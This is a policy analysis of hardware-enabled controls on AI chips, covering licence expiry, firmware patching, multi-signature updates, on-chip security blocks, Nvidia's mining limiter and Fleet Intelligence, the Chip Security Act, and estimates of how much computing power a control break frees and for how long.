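Suppose firmware version 7 has a flaw that lets the owner switch off the licence check. Licences last 30 days, and the maker releases a corrected version 8 on 10 March. The outcome depends on whether the owner uses the flaw before the current licence expires.

| Date | Owner does not use the flaw | Owner uses the flaw first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The chip receives a licence that lasts until 31 March | The same |
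| 8 March | The licence check still works | The owner switches off the licence check |
| 10 March | The maker releases version 8 | The owner keeps version 7 |
| 31 March | The licence expires, and the issuer offers a new one only for version 8 | The licence expires, but the chip keeps running |
| 1 April | The owner installs version 8 to keep using the chip | The owner needs neither the update nor another licence |

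The control recovers completely if the owner has not used the flaw and the chip still has a secret that nobody has copied. The patched version can also raise an anti-rollback counter, so the owner cannot later return to the flawed one.

An owner who acts on 8 March may have to repeat the attack after every restart, but can do so because version 7 still has a valid signature and the same flaw. The maker could make this harder by having the chip start with no remaining allowance. If the flawed code then runs only on a licensed chip, a power cut after 31 March would end the owner's access. If the flaw is in the code that reads licences, the owner could still repeat the attack after a power cut.

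The issuer may still detect chips that have not been updated by asking for an attestation signed with the version 8 key before it issues a licence. The owner cannot produce one without installing version 8 or stealing a deeper secret. If the owner cannot provide it, the issuer can send inspectors or stop selling to the owner, but the licence no longer restricts what those chips can do.

The minimum version stated in the licence is a weaker safeguard because, as on AMD's Naples, the flawed firmware itself enforces it.

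Shorter licences leave owners less time to use a flaw. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner with a three-month licence could ignore an update for three months. If the issuer spread its renewals evenly, half of all chips would have more than 45 days left on their licences on the day a flaw became public. Daily licences would reduce the longest wait to a day, but they would burden operators, and an outage at the issuer could stop thousands of honest users' chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through a data diode, a device that lets data into a secure site but not out.

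The chip also needs a reliable way to tell when a licence has expired. If the chip counts operations instead of days, its owner can leave it idle and keep the old licence and firmware until someone publishes an attack. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this risk.

### Who approves the repair

Petrie and Aarne's design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), consists of a small processor that checks how the AI chip is used and a secure enclosure around the hardware. The rules are in software so that governments or other parties can change them later.

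Someone therefore has to decide which updates the processor accepts. On a phone, the maker's signature is enough. FlexHEG could require signatures from at least *k* of *n* parties, so that no company or government could loosen or tighten the rules alone. The processor hashes the new firmware, counts the valid signatures from different authorised parties, and accepts the update once it has *k*.

Requiring several signatures also helps after a key theft. If five of seven parties must sign each update, a thief with four keys cannot approve anything, and the seven parties can sign an update that replaces the stolen keys. A thief with five keys could approve an update that removes everyone else. But any three parties can block an update, including an urgent security fix. In an international agreement, a country that had found a way to exploit a flaw would have a reason to delay the repair. Petrie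 and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different kinds of update. A lower threshold for security fixes would make obstruction harder, but would also make it easier to pass off a harmful change as a fix.

Some owners would not buy a chip that other parties could restrict without limit. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a permanent fallback, a minimal set of rules that slows the chip somewhat but that nobody can revoke. They concede that nobody could patch a flaw in the fallback without the owner's cooperation. The fallback would share this weakness with a boot ROM. An owner could switch to the fallback to exploit such a flaw, so it should be as simple as possible and slow the chip enough to make switching unattractive.

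The enclosure guards against physical attacks. For controls that only report, Petrie and Aarne consider visible evidence of tampering enough, since it keeps anyone from secretly tampering with many chips. For controls that restrict future use, the enclosure should permanently disable the chip before an attacker reaches the keys. An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set the goal of leaving "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without destroying the device, and listed nanothermite, which burns at very high temperature, as one way to destroy it.

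An enclosure does not stop an attack that arrives as data. If the processor mishandles a malformed licence, the owner can take control of it through its normal connection without triggering the enclosure's sensors. FlexHEG would then have to recover through an update, with the same timing problems as in the licence example.

### Repeating the check across the chip

One way to make a licence check harder to remove is to build thousands of them. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading small "security blocks" throughout each AI chip. Each would control a simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or directing data, and would work as follows:

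1. When the chip is switched on, the block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and at zero the block stops working.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. The blocks in the main design also contain no secrets, because they need only the authoriser's public key, which is built into the circuit. An attacker using a method like that of Chuang and colleagues would therefore find no secret key to steal.

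Repetition helps much more against physical attacks than against mistakes that all the blocks share.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the chip | What keeps or restores control |
|---|---|---|
| The owner alters or glitches some blocks | The other blocks still stop the chip | The remaining blocks |
| Some useful calculations bypass every block | The owner can run those calculations freely | Only a new chip design |
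| Someone steals the authoriser's private key | Every block with the matching public key accepts forged licences | Blocks that use another key |
| Someone breaks the signature algorithm | Every block that uses it accepts forged licences | Blocks of a different design |

The maker cannot patch the blocks, because their logic and the public key are part of the silicon. Petrie proposes combining several designs on one chip. The main one uses elliptic-curve signatures, others could use algorithms that resist quantum computers, and some could use no cryptography at all. If each of three designs controlled a third of the blocks, breaking one would leave the other two working. Petrie also suggests using different authorisation keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from a stolen key, and requiring several independent keyholders to approve each licence.

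The version without cryptography gets weaker over time. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and every monthly licence reveals 50 that the block picks at random. After about five years and 100 licences, an eavesdropper could know half of the bits. To forge the next licence, the attacker would have to guess about 25 unknown bits, which would take around 2^25 attempts, or roughly a year at one attempt per second. Nobody can refill the block with new secrets, so this version is best used as a backup for the other designs.

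Owners would have reason to worry about an off-switch they do not control, because every chip would stop permanently if somebody destroyed all the authorisation keys. Petrie proposes backing up the keys in several countries, and issuing licences that last for days so that a network failure does not stop the chips immediately. The backups make a permanent shutdown less likely but give thieves more places to look for the keys.

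Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, warned in a 2024 essay that a determined owner may defeat on-chip controls, that new chips take years to replace old ones, and that a simpler measure may give a government the same assurance. Petrie's design resists a determined owner better than a single firmware check does, but it doesn't help with chips already sold. Heim and Janet Egan of CNAS later argued that America should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them. A customer who rents never touches the hardware, and the provider can close the account at any time. But the provider still has to know who the customer is, and a dishonest provider has the same access to the chips as any other owner.

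### Limits on linking chips and on their use

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed. Limiting how many chips can be linked would therefore hinder such training but leave the chips useful for smaller jobs. A 2024 working paper from the research organisation RAND, by Gabriel Kulp, Heim and others, proposed a "fixed set", in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small, predetermined group of other chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections, so that chips need the right keys to join a cluster.

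The network hardware and its keys enforce the limit on cluster size. Breaking one chip gains the owner little because the intact chips still reject the connection. To build a larger cluster, the owner has to break every chip that will join it or steal a key that they all accept. If the chips regularly need new connection keys from outside, an issuer can withhold them until the owner installs a fix. This doesn't work if the factory sets the group permanently, because the chips then need no new keys.

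A limit on the total size of a training run is more fragile. In one of Petrie and Aarne's designs, a processor on each AI chip handles all incoming and outgoing data and counts the chip's operations. When it sends data to another chip, it attaches a log of how many operations each contributing chip performed. The receiving chip's processor adds these entries to its own log. It keeps the entries separate because a single running total would count some work twice when data travels back and forth.

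The processors could then stop a job at, for example, 10^26 operations. They would also delay data from outside the cluster by three months to prevent an owner from splitting a larger job into pieces. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 operations would then take at least 30 months.

But a single compromised processor could defeat the count. Suppose a thousand chips have performed 5 × 10^25 operations on a model, and the owner sends the result through a chip with a broken processor, which passes the model on with an almost empty log. The other processors would accept its key as genuine, so they would not impose the three-month delay and would start counting from almost zero. To restore the control, the intact processors have to be updated to reject the key. The owner can decline a voluntary update, but if the next licence requires it, the owner has to accept it to keep using those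 chips.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict how owners use its GPUs. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many gaming cards that gamers could not find any. That February, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. The company said a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

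Within weeks, Nvidia itself undid the limiter by releasing a test driver that let many owners mine at full speed. It said it had included internal development code by mistake. Nvidia removed the driver from its website, but owners had already saved copies. The driver had a genuine Nvidia signature, and cards already sold continued to accept it.

Nvidia could fix only new cards. In May 2021 it began shipping RTX 3060s with a revised limiter that required a newer driver, and it added limiters to new cards of several other models. Programmers worked on evading the detection, and by August the mining program NBMiner reached about 70% of full speed on limited cards. In February 2022, hackers who had stolen files from Nvidia demanded that it remove the limiter. That May, the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on most of the affected models. Ethereum stopped using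 mining in September 2022, and a driver released the next month no longer seemed to apply the limit.

Nvidia could withdraw only the download link. The cards did not need a licence or a connection to Nvidia's servers, and miners had no reason to replace a driver that worked. Gamers often need new drivers for new games, but the limiter was not aimed at them.

The limiter is an imperfect guide to AI chip controls. It protected a product for gamers and only slowed the cards down, so Nvidia had less reason to harden it than it would a control required for national security. An expiring licence would also have given Nvidia another chance to enforce a fix. But better hardware would not have prevented the mistake with the test driver, because Nvidia had signed the driver and no other signature was required. FlexHEG's requirement for several signatures could have helped if the other signers had tested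 the driver first.

### Attested records of training

A training record could let an AI developer prove how much computing power or which data went into a model without handing over the model. The chip's measuring logic produces the record, and its attestation key signs it. An owner who breaks either one can make a large training run look small.

The verifier cannot stop the computing by rejecting a record, but rejection matters if the developer needs the record to convince someone, such as a regulator, a customer or another country. If a government allows a model on its market only with an accepted record, rejection can do the developer serious commercial harm even if the controls no longer work on any of the chips involved. Rejection does not harm a developer that intends to keep the model secret.

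Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient for this purpose, because the attestation shows which version of the rules the chip was applying. Developers who want their records accepted have to install the version the verifier requires. The maker can therefore restore trust in future records without forcing an update, as long as the attacker has not taken the root secret.

Trust in older records is harder to restore, since a thief with the key can sign a false record and backdate it. A developer can guard against this by sending the verifier a hash of each record as soon as the chip produces it. If someone stole the key in April, the verifier could still accept records whose hashes arrived in March, but not a record dated March whose hash never arrived. This works only if the verifier knows when the theft happened. If a training run was under way at the time, auditors may have to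 recompute parts of it, or the developer may have to do without a full record.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have started with controls that only report. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, was planning a bill to track exported AI chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting. The Chip Security Act, introduced that month and cosponsored by Foster, begins with tracking. According to Legis1, the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three permitted methods: inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves.

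The bill has not yet passed Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) predicted that the Senate would add it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November it was still one of three chip-security bills being considered for inclusion in the defence bill, according to Newsroom America.

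The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but put nothing in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as evidence that the technology will not work. It also notes that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use.

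Another objection, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, is that required location features could introduce vulnerabilities into the systems that use the chips. The Action Fund answers that the bill does not mandate a specific technology and would allow periodic audits at sites without an internet connection. This answer is persuasive for software that owners can update or remove, but less so for a mechanism in the silicon, because a flaw there would stay in every chip sold.

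For flaws found after sale, the bill relies mainly on studies and later rules. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* explains that the commerce secretary would have a year to assess further security measures, including ways to prevent tampering, and the vulnerabilities of each. The secretary could then require additional mechanisms within two years of the assessment. Annual reviews, which could add or replace requirements, would begin two years after the bill became law and continue for three years. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, additional mechanisms might not be compulsory until early 2030. New export requirements can improve chips sold after they take effect, but they do not repair those already abroad. As introduced, the bill also required exporters to tell the government if they learned that someone had tampered with a chip, which could help investigators find a break but would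 not restore the control.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has introduced its own location-checking software. In December 2025, it described the software as an optional service that customers install themselves and that cannot change how a GPU works. It also said that its GPUs have no kill switches or hardware tracking technology. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

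Fleet Intelligence infers a GPU's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It also uses Nvidia's attestation service to check the GPU's integrity against published reference values. Nvidia's installation instructions limit attestation in Fleet Intelligence to Blackwell and newer GPUs, so Hopper GPUs such as the H100 can use the software only without it. On those machines, a dishonest operator may not need to break the root of trust, because the reporting program is open source and runs on a server that the operator controls.

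If Fleet Intelligence reveals a GPU in a forbidden country, Nvidia has no technical means to switch it off, as TechSpot points out. Nvidia can refuse to sell the operator more GPUs, which is a real threat to a growing neocloud, but smugglers can try to avoid this by buying through other companies. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

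When Nvidia announced the requirement, it did not explain what it would do if a GPU's attestation was found to be broken after sale. It could update the reporting software, revoke the affected certificates and inspect more sites. A neocloud that wanted to keep buying from Nvidia would probably cooperate. None of these steps would restore control over a GPU whose owner had stopped reporting.

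## How much computing power a break frees, and for how long

An AI chip that has escaped its controls stays free until it fails or its owner retires it. A break therefore frees a limited amount of computing power for a limited time. A simple product gives a rough estimate:

freed capacity = K × f × d × x × s

- K is the computing power of all the world's AI chips when the flaw comes to light.
- f is the share of K in chips that have the flaw.
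- d is the factor by which the flawed stock grows before the maker ships corrected chips.
- x is the share of flawed capacity whose owners can exploit the flaw and do so.
- s is the share of those chips still in service. It starts at 1 and falls with time.

The terms are not fully independent, because owners who rely on freed chips have a reason to keep them running after others would have replaced them. As a result, s may fall more slowly for these chips than for the rest of their generation.

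### Waiting for corrected chips

If the maker can correct a flaw by burning fuses at the factory, the fix may take only a few months, as it did for the Nintendo Switch. A change to the silicon usually takes longer, but there is little public evidence on how much longer.

The nearest case to a new boot ROM is a change to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In August 2024 Nvidia said it had changed a mask for these chips to increase the share that came out of the factory working. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company accounts, puts sales of the B200, a Blackwell chip, at about 200,000 in the last quarter of 2024 and 520,000 in the next. Nvidia therefore reached high volume about half a year after the announcement, but it had begun the work earlier. A new boot ROM would also need more testing, because the Blackwell change did not alter what the chip does.

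Old chips also keep selling after their successors arrive. Epoch AI's figures show about 700,000 H100s and H200s sold between January and October 2025, after Blackwell's first quarter on the market. A maker could withdraw a flawed chip from sale but would lose a lot of revenue.

The wait for corrected chips matters because the industry is growing fast. Suppose the flawed generation makes up 40% of the world's computing capacity and 60% of new sales, and total capacity doubles every nine months. The flawed stock would grow to 1.9 times its original size if corrected chips took six months to arrive, and to 3.3 times if they took a year.

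### Which owners use the flaw

Most AI chips belong to companies with a lot to lose. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If flawed chips were spread among owners in the same proportions and none of these five companies used the flaw, x would be at most 29%.

Buyers of smuggled chips are a much smaller group. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that trade data from 2024 and 2025 are consistent with about $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. At $25,000 each, that would buy 120,000 H100s, or fewer if the sum includes other server parts. Other smuggling routes would add to this.

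A government that violated an international agreement could order every company on its territory to use the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China. A break could therefore free most of the flawed chips from a treaty, even if it freed only a few per cent of them from an export control.

The share of affected chips whose owners exploit the flaw can also rise over time. When a large cloud company sells its old servers, the chips may pass from an owner who would never have used the flaw to one who bought them to exploit it.

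### How long the chips last

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Tom's Hardware attributes 220 of them to the GPUs or their memory and calculates an annual failure rate of about 9%.

That rate overstates how many chips fail permanently, because some jobs are interrupted even though no chip is broken. *Leto* (2026) cites records from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training software resolved 73% of failures.

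The Titan supercomputer, an older machine with 18,688 GPUs, provides a longer record. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of its operation and found that reliability depended on how well the GPUs shed heat. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the study's survival curves as showing that over 95% of GPUs in the best-cooled part of the machine were still working after three years. After six years, survival there ranged from over 60% to over 90%, depending on position. However, Titan's operators had to carry out three rounds of repairs across the machine.

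Goedecke also traces a common claim that AI chips last "three years at the most" to an anonymous investor quoting an anonymous Google engineer. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Neither statement is hard data, but the second is about a known fleet.

An owner who has broken a control may lose access to the maker's repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. The table shows how much computing power would be left if every failure at these rates were permanent, with Titan for comparison.

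| Losses | Left after 3 years | Left after 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Titan's best-cooled GPUs, with repairs | Over 95% | Over 60% to over 90% |
| 9% a year, as calculated from Meta's run | 75% | 57% |
| 2% a month, IBM's lower figure | 48% | 23% |
| 5% a month, IBM's upper figure | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are pessimistic, because an owner can fix some failures without the vendor and take parts from dead machines. The rows still suggest that refusing repairs could considerably shorten the life of freed chips.

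Owners lose less computing power to failures they can repair. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a run on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day but still spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) estimates that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cope with GPU failures.

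Withholding software works more slowly. Most AI programs use Nvidia's CUDA software to run on its GPUs. CUDA 13, released in 2025, dropped support for the Volta generation of chips from 2017. Owners of those chips can keep using older versions of CUDA, but new AI programs may eventually not work with those versions.

Many chips leave service before they break. In *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), David Bader, a professor of data science, gives a GPU 18 to 24 months of useful life for training and another five years for running finished models. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports an investment manager's view that the hardware can be worthless in as little as three years. Both estimates depend on the owner being able to buy something better. An owner cut off from new chips cannot, so the chips' physical lifetime is a better guide to how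 long that owner will use them.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI capacity in early 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit in which a B200 counts as about 2.5. If K is 15 million, f is 40%, d is 1.9 for a six-month wait, and we assume x is 5%, the break frees about 570,000 H100-equivalents. After three years of losses at 9% a year, about 430,000 are left, enough for 26 clusters the size of the one that trained Llama 3 405B.

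### A shrinking share of a growing total

Chips owned by others soon outnumber those freed by a break. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure measures new sales. The total stock can grow at a different rate, but Epoch AI found that it recently grew by a similar amount, 2.6-fold in a year.

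Suppose, then, that the total doubles every nine months, and that a flawed generation holds 40% of it on the day the maker stops selling it. After m months its share is

40% × 2^(−m/9)

which gives 20% after nine months and 10% after eighteen. The calculation assumes that growth continues, that every new chip has the correction and that no chips fail. The first assumption matters most:

| Growth of the total stock | Share after 9 months | After 18 months | After 36 months |
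|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 9 months | 20% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Doubles every 18 months | 28% | 20% | 10% |
| Doubles every 36 months | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Sales stop growing but stay at their current level | 24% | 17% | 11% |

Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed since 2024, though they are not statistically significant. In the last row, the share initially falls almost as fast as in the first row, but after three years it is four times as large.

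Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, followed a similar path, though no flaw was involved. Epoch AI estimates that Ampere's share of all Nvidia computing power fell from 87% at the end of 2022 to 21% two years later, halving about once a year. Ampere's total capacity rose by about a tenth over those two years because Nvidia was still selling the chips for part of that time. The estimate assumes that chips wear out after five years on average.

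In the earlier example, the 570,000 freed H100-equivalents are about 2.4% of the world's computing capacity when corrected chips arrive. Three years later, at the same growth rate, the remaining 430,000 are about 0.1%. The share of a single country's capacity may be far higher. If all the freed chips were in a country with a tenth of the world's capacity, they would initially make up about a quarter of that country's capacity.

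### Better algorithms on the same chips

Although their share shrinks, the freed chips can do more each year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to training computation, F:

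C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated k at 0.168 using three families of Meta's Llama models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

A sixfold gain each year compounds to 6^1.5, or about 15-fold, over eighteen months. If a group of chips could carry out a training run of 10^25 operations on the day of the break, then eighteen months later it could train a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations on that day. If 9% of the chips fail each year and nobody repairs them, the gain is still about thirteenfold.

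The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues found yearly gains from 1-fold to 50-fold across the three families, which compound over eighteen months to between no gain and a gain of about 350-fold. They also assumed that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs. The gain on freed chips may be smaller than average, because some newer methods use number formats that older chips do not support. The A100, for example, has no hardware for the 8-bit floating-point numbers that the H100 can use in training.

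Owners of freed chips also need access to the better methods. They can get much of the benefit by downloading finished models that have been released openly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that, since January, such models had trailed the best closed ones by four months.

### Relative limits and fixed thresholds

Some controls, such as an export control meant to preserve a lead in AI, aim to keep one party's computing power well below another's. Better algorithms do little to upset such a limit if both sides can use them, since the gains roughly cancel out. The limit depends on the ratio of the two sides' computing power, so the freed chips matter less as the leading side adds new ones. The limit recovers without repairs to old chips, provided that the leading side keeps adding chips and the other side cannot buy or build them as quickly.

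Other controls aim to keep a particular capability out of reach, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose that training such a model takes 10^27 operations on the day of the break, and the freed chips can perform 10^26 in the time their owner is willing to wait. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, the chips reach it after

log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

or about 15 months. By then their share of the world's capacity has fallen by more than two-thirds, but that does not make the model any less dangerous. The same holds for a legal limit of 10^26 operations per training run. To prevent the same capability, regulators would have to lower the limit sixfold every year.

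If the computing power needed to reach a fixed threshold keeps falling, people with uncontrolled hardware will eventually reach it too, so the harm from a break lies in how much sooner the freed chips let someone do so. Chips that multiply an owner's capacity by R bring the date forward by log R / log 6 years, which is about 5 months for a doubling and 15 months for a tenfold increase. Defenders could have used that time to develop vaccines or fix vulnerable software, perhaps helped by the rest of the world's growing computing power.

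If algorithms improved more slowly, an owner would take longer to reach the threshold, but freed chips would shorten the wait by more. If the computing power required only halved each year, an owner who doubled their capacity would reach the threshold a year earlier.
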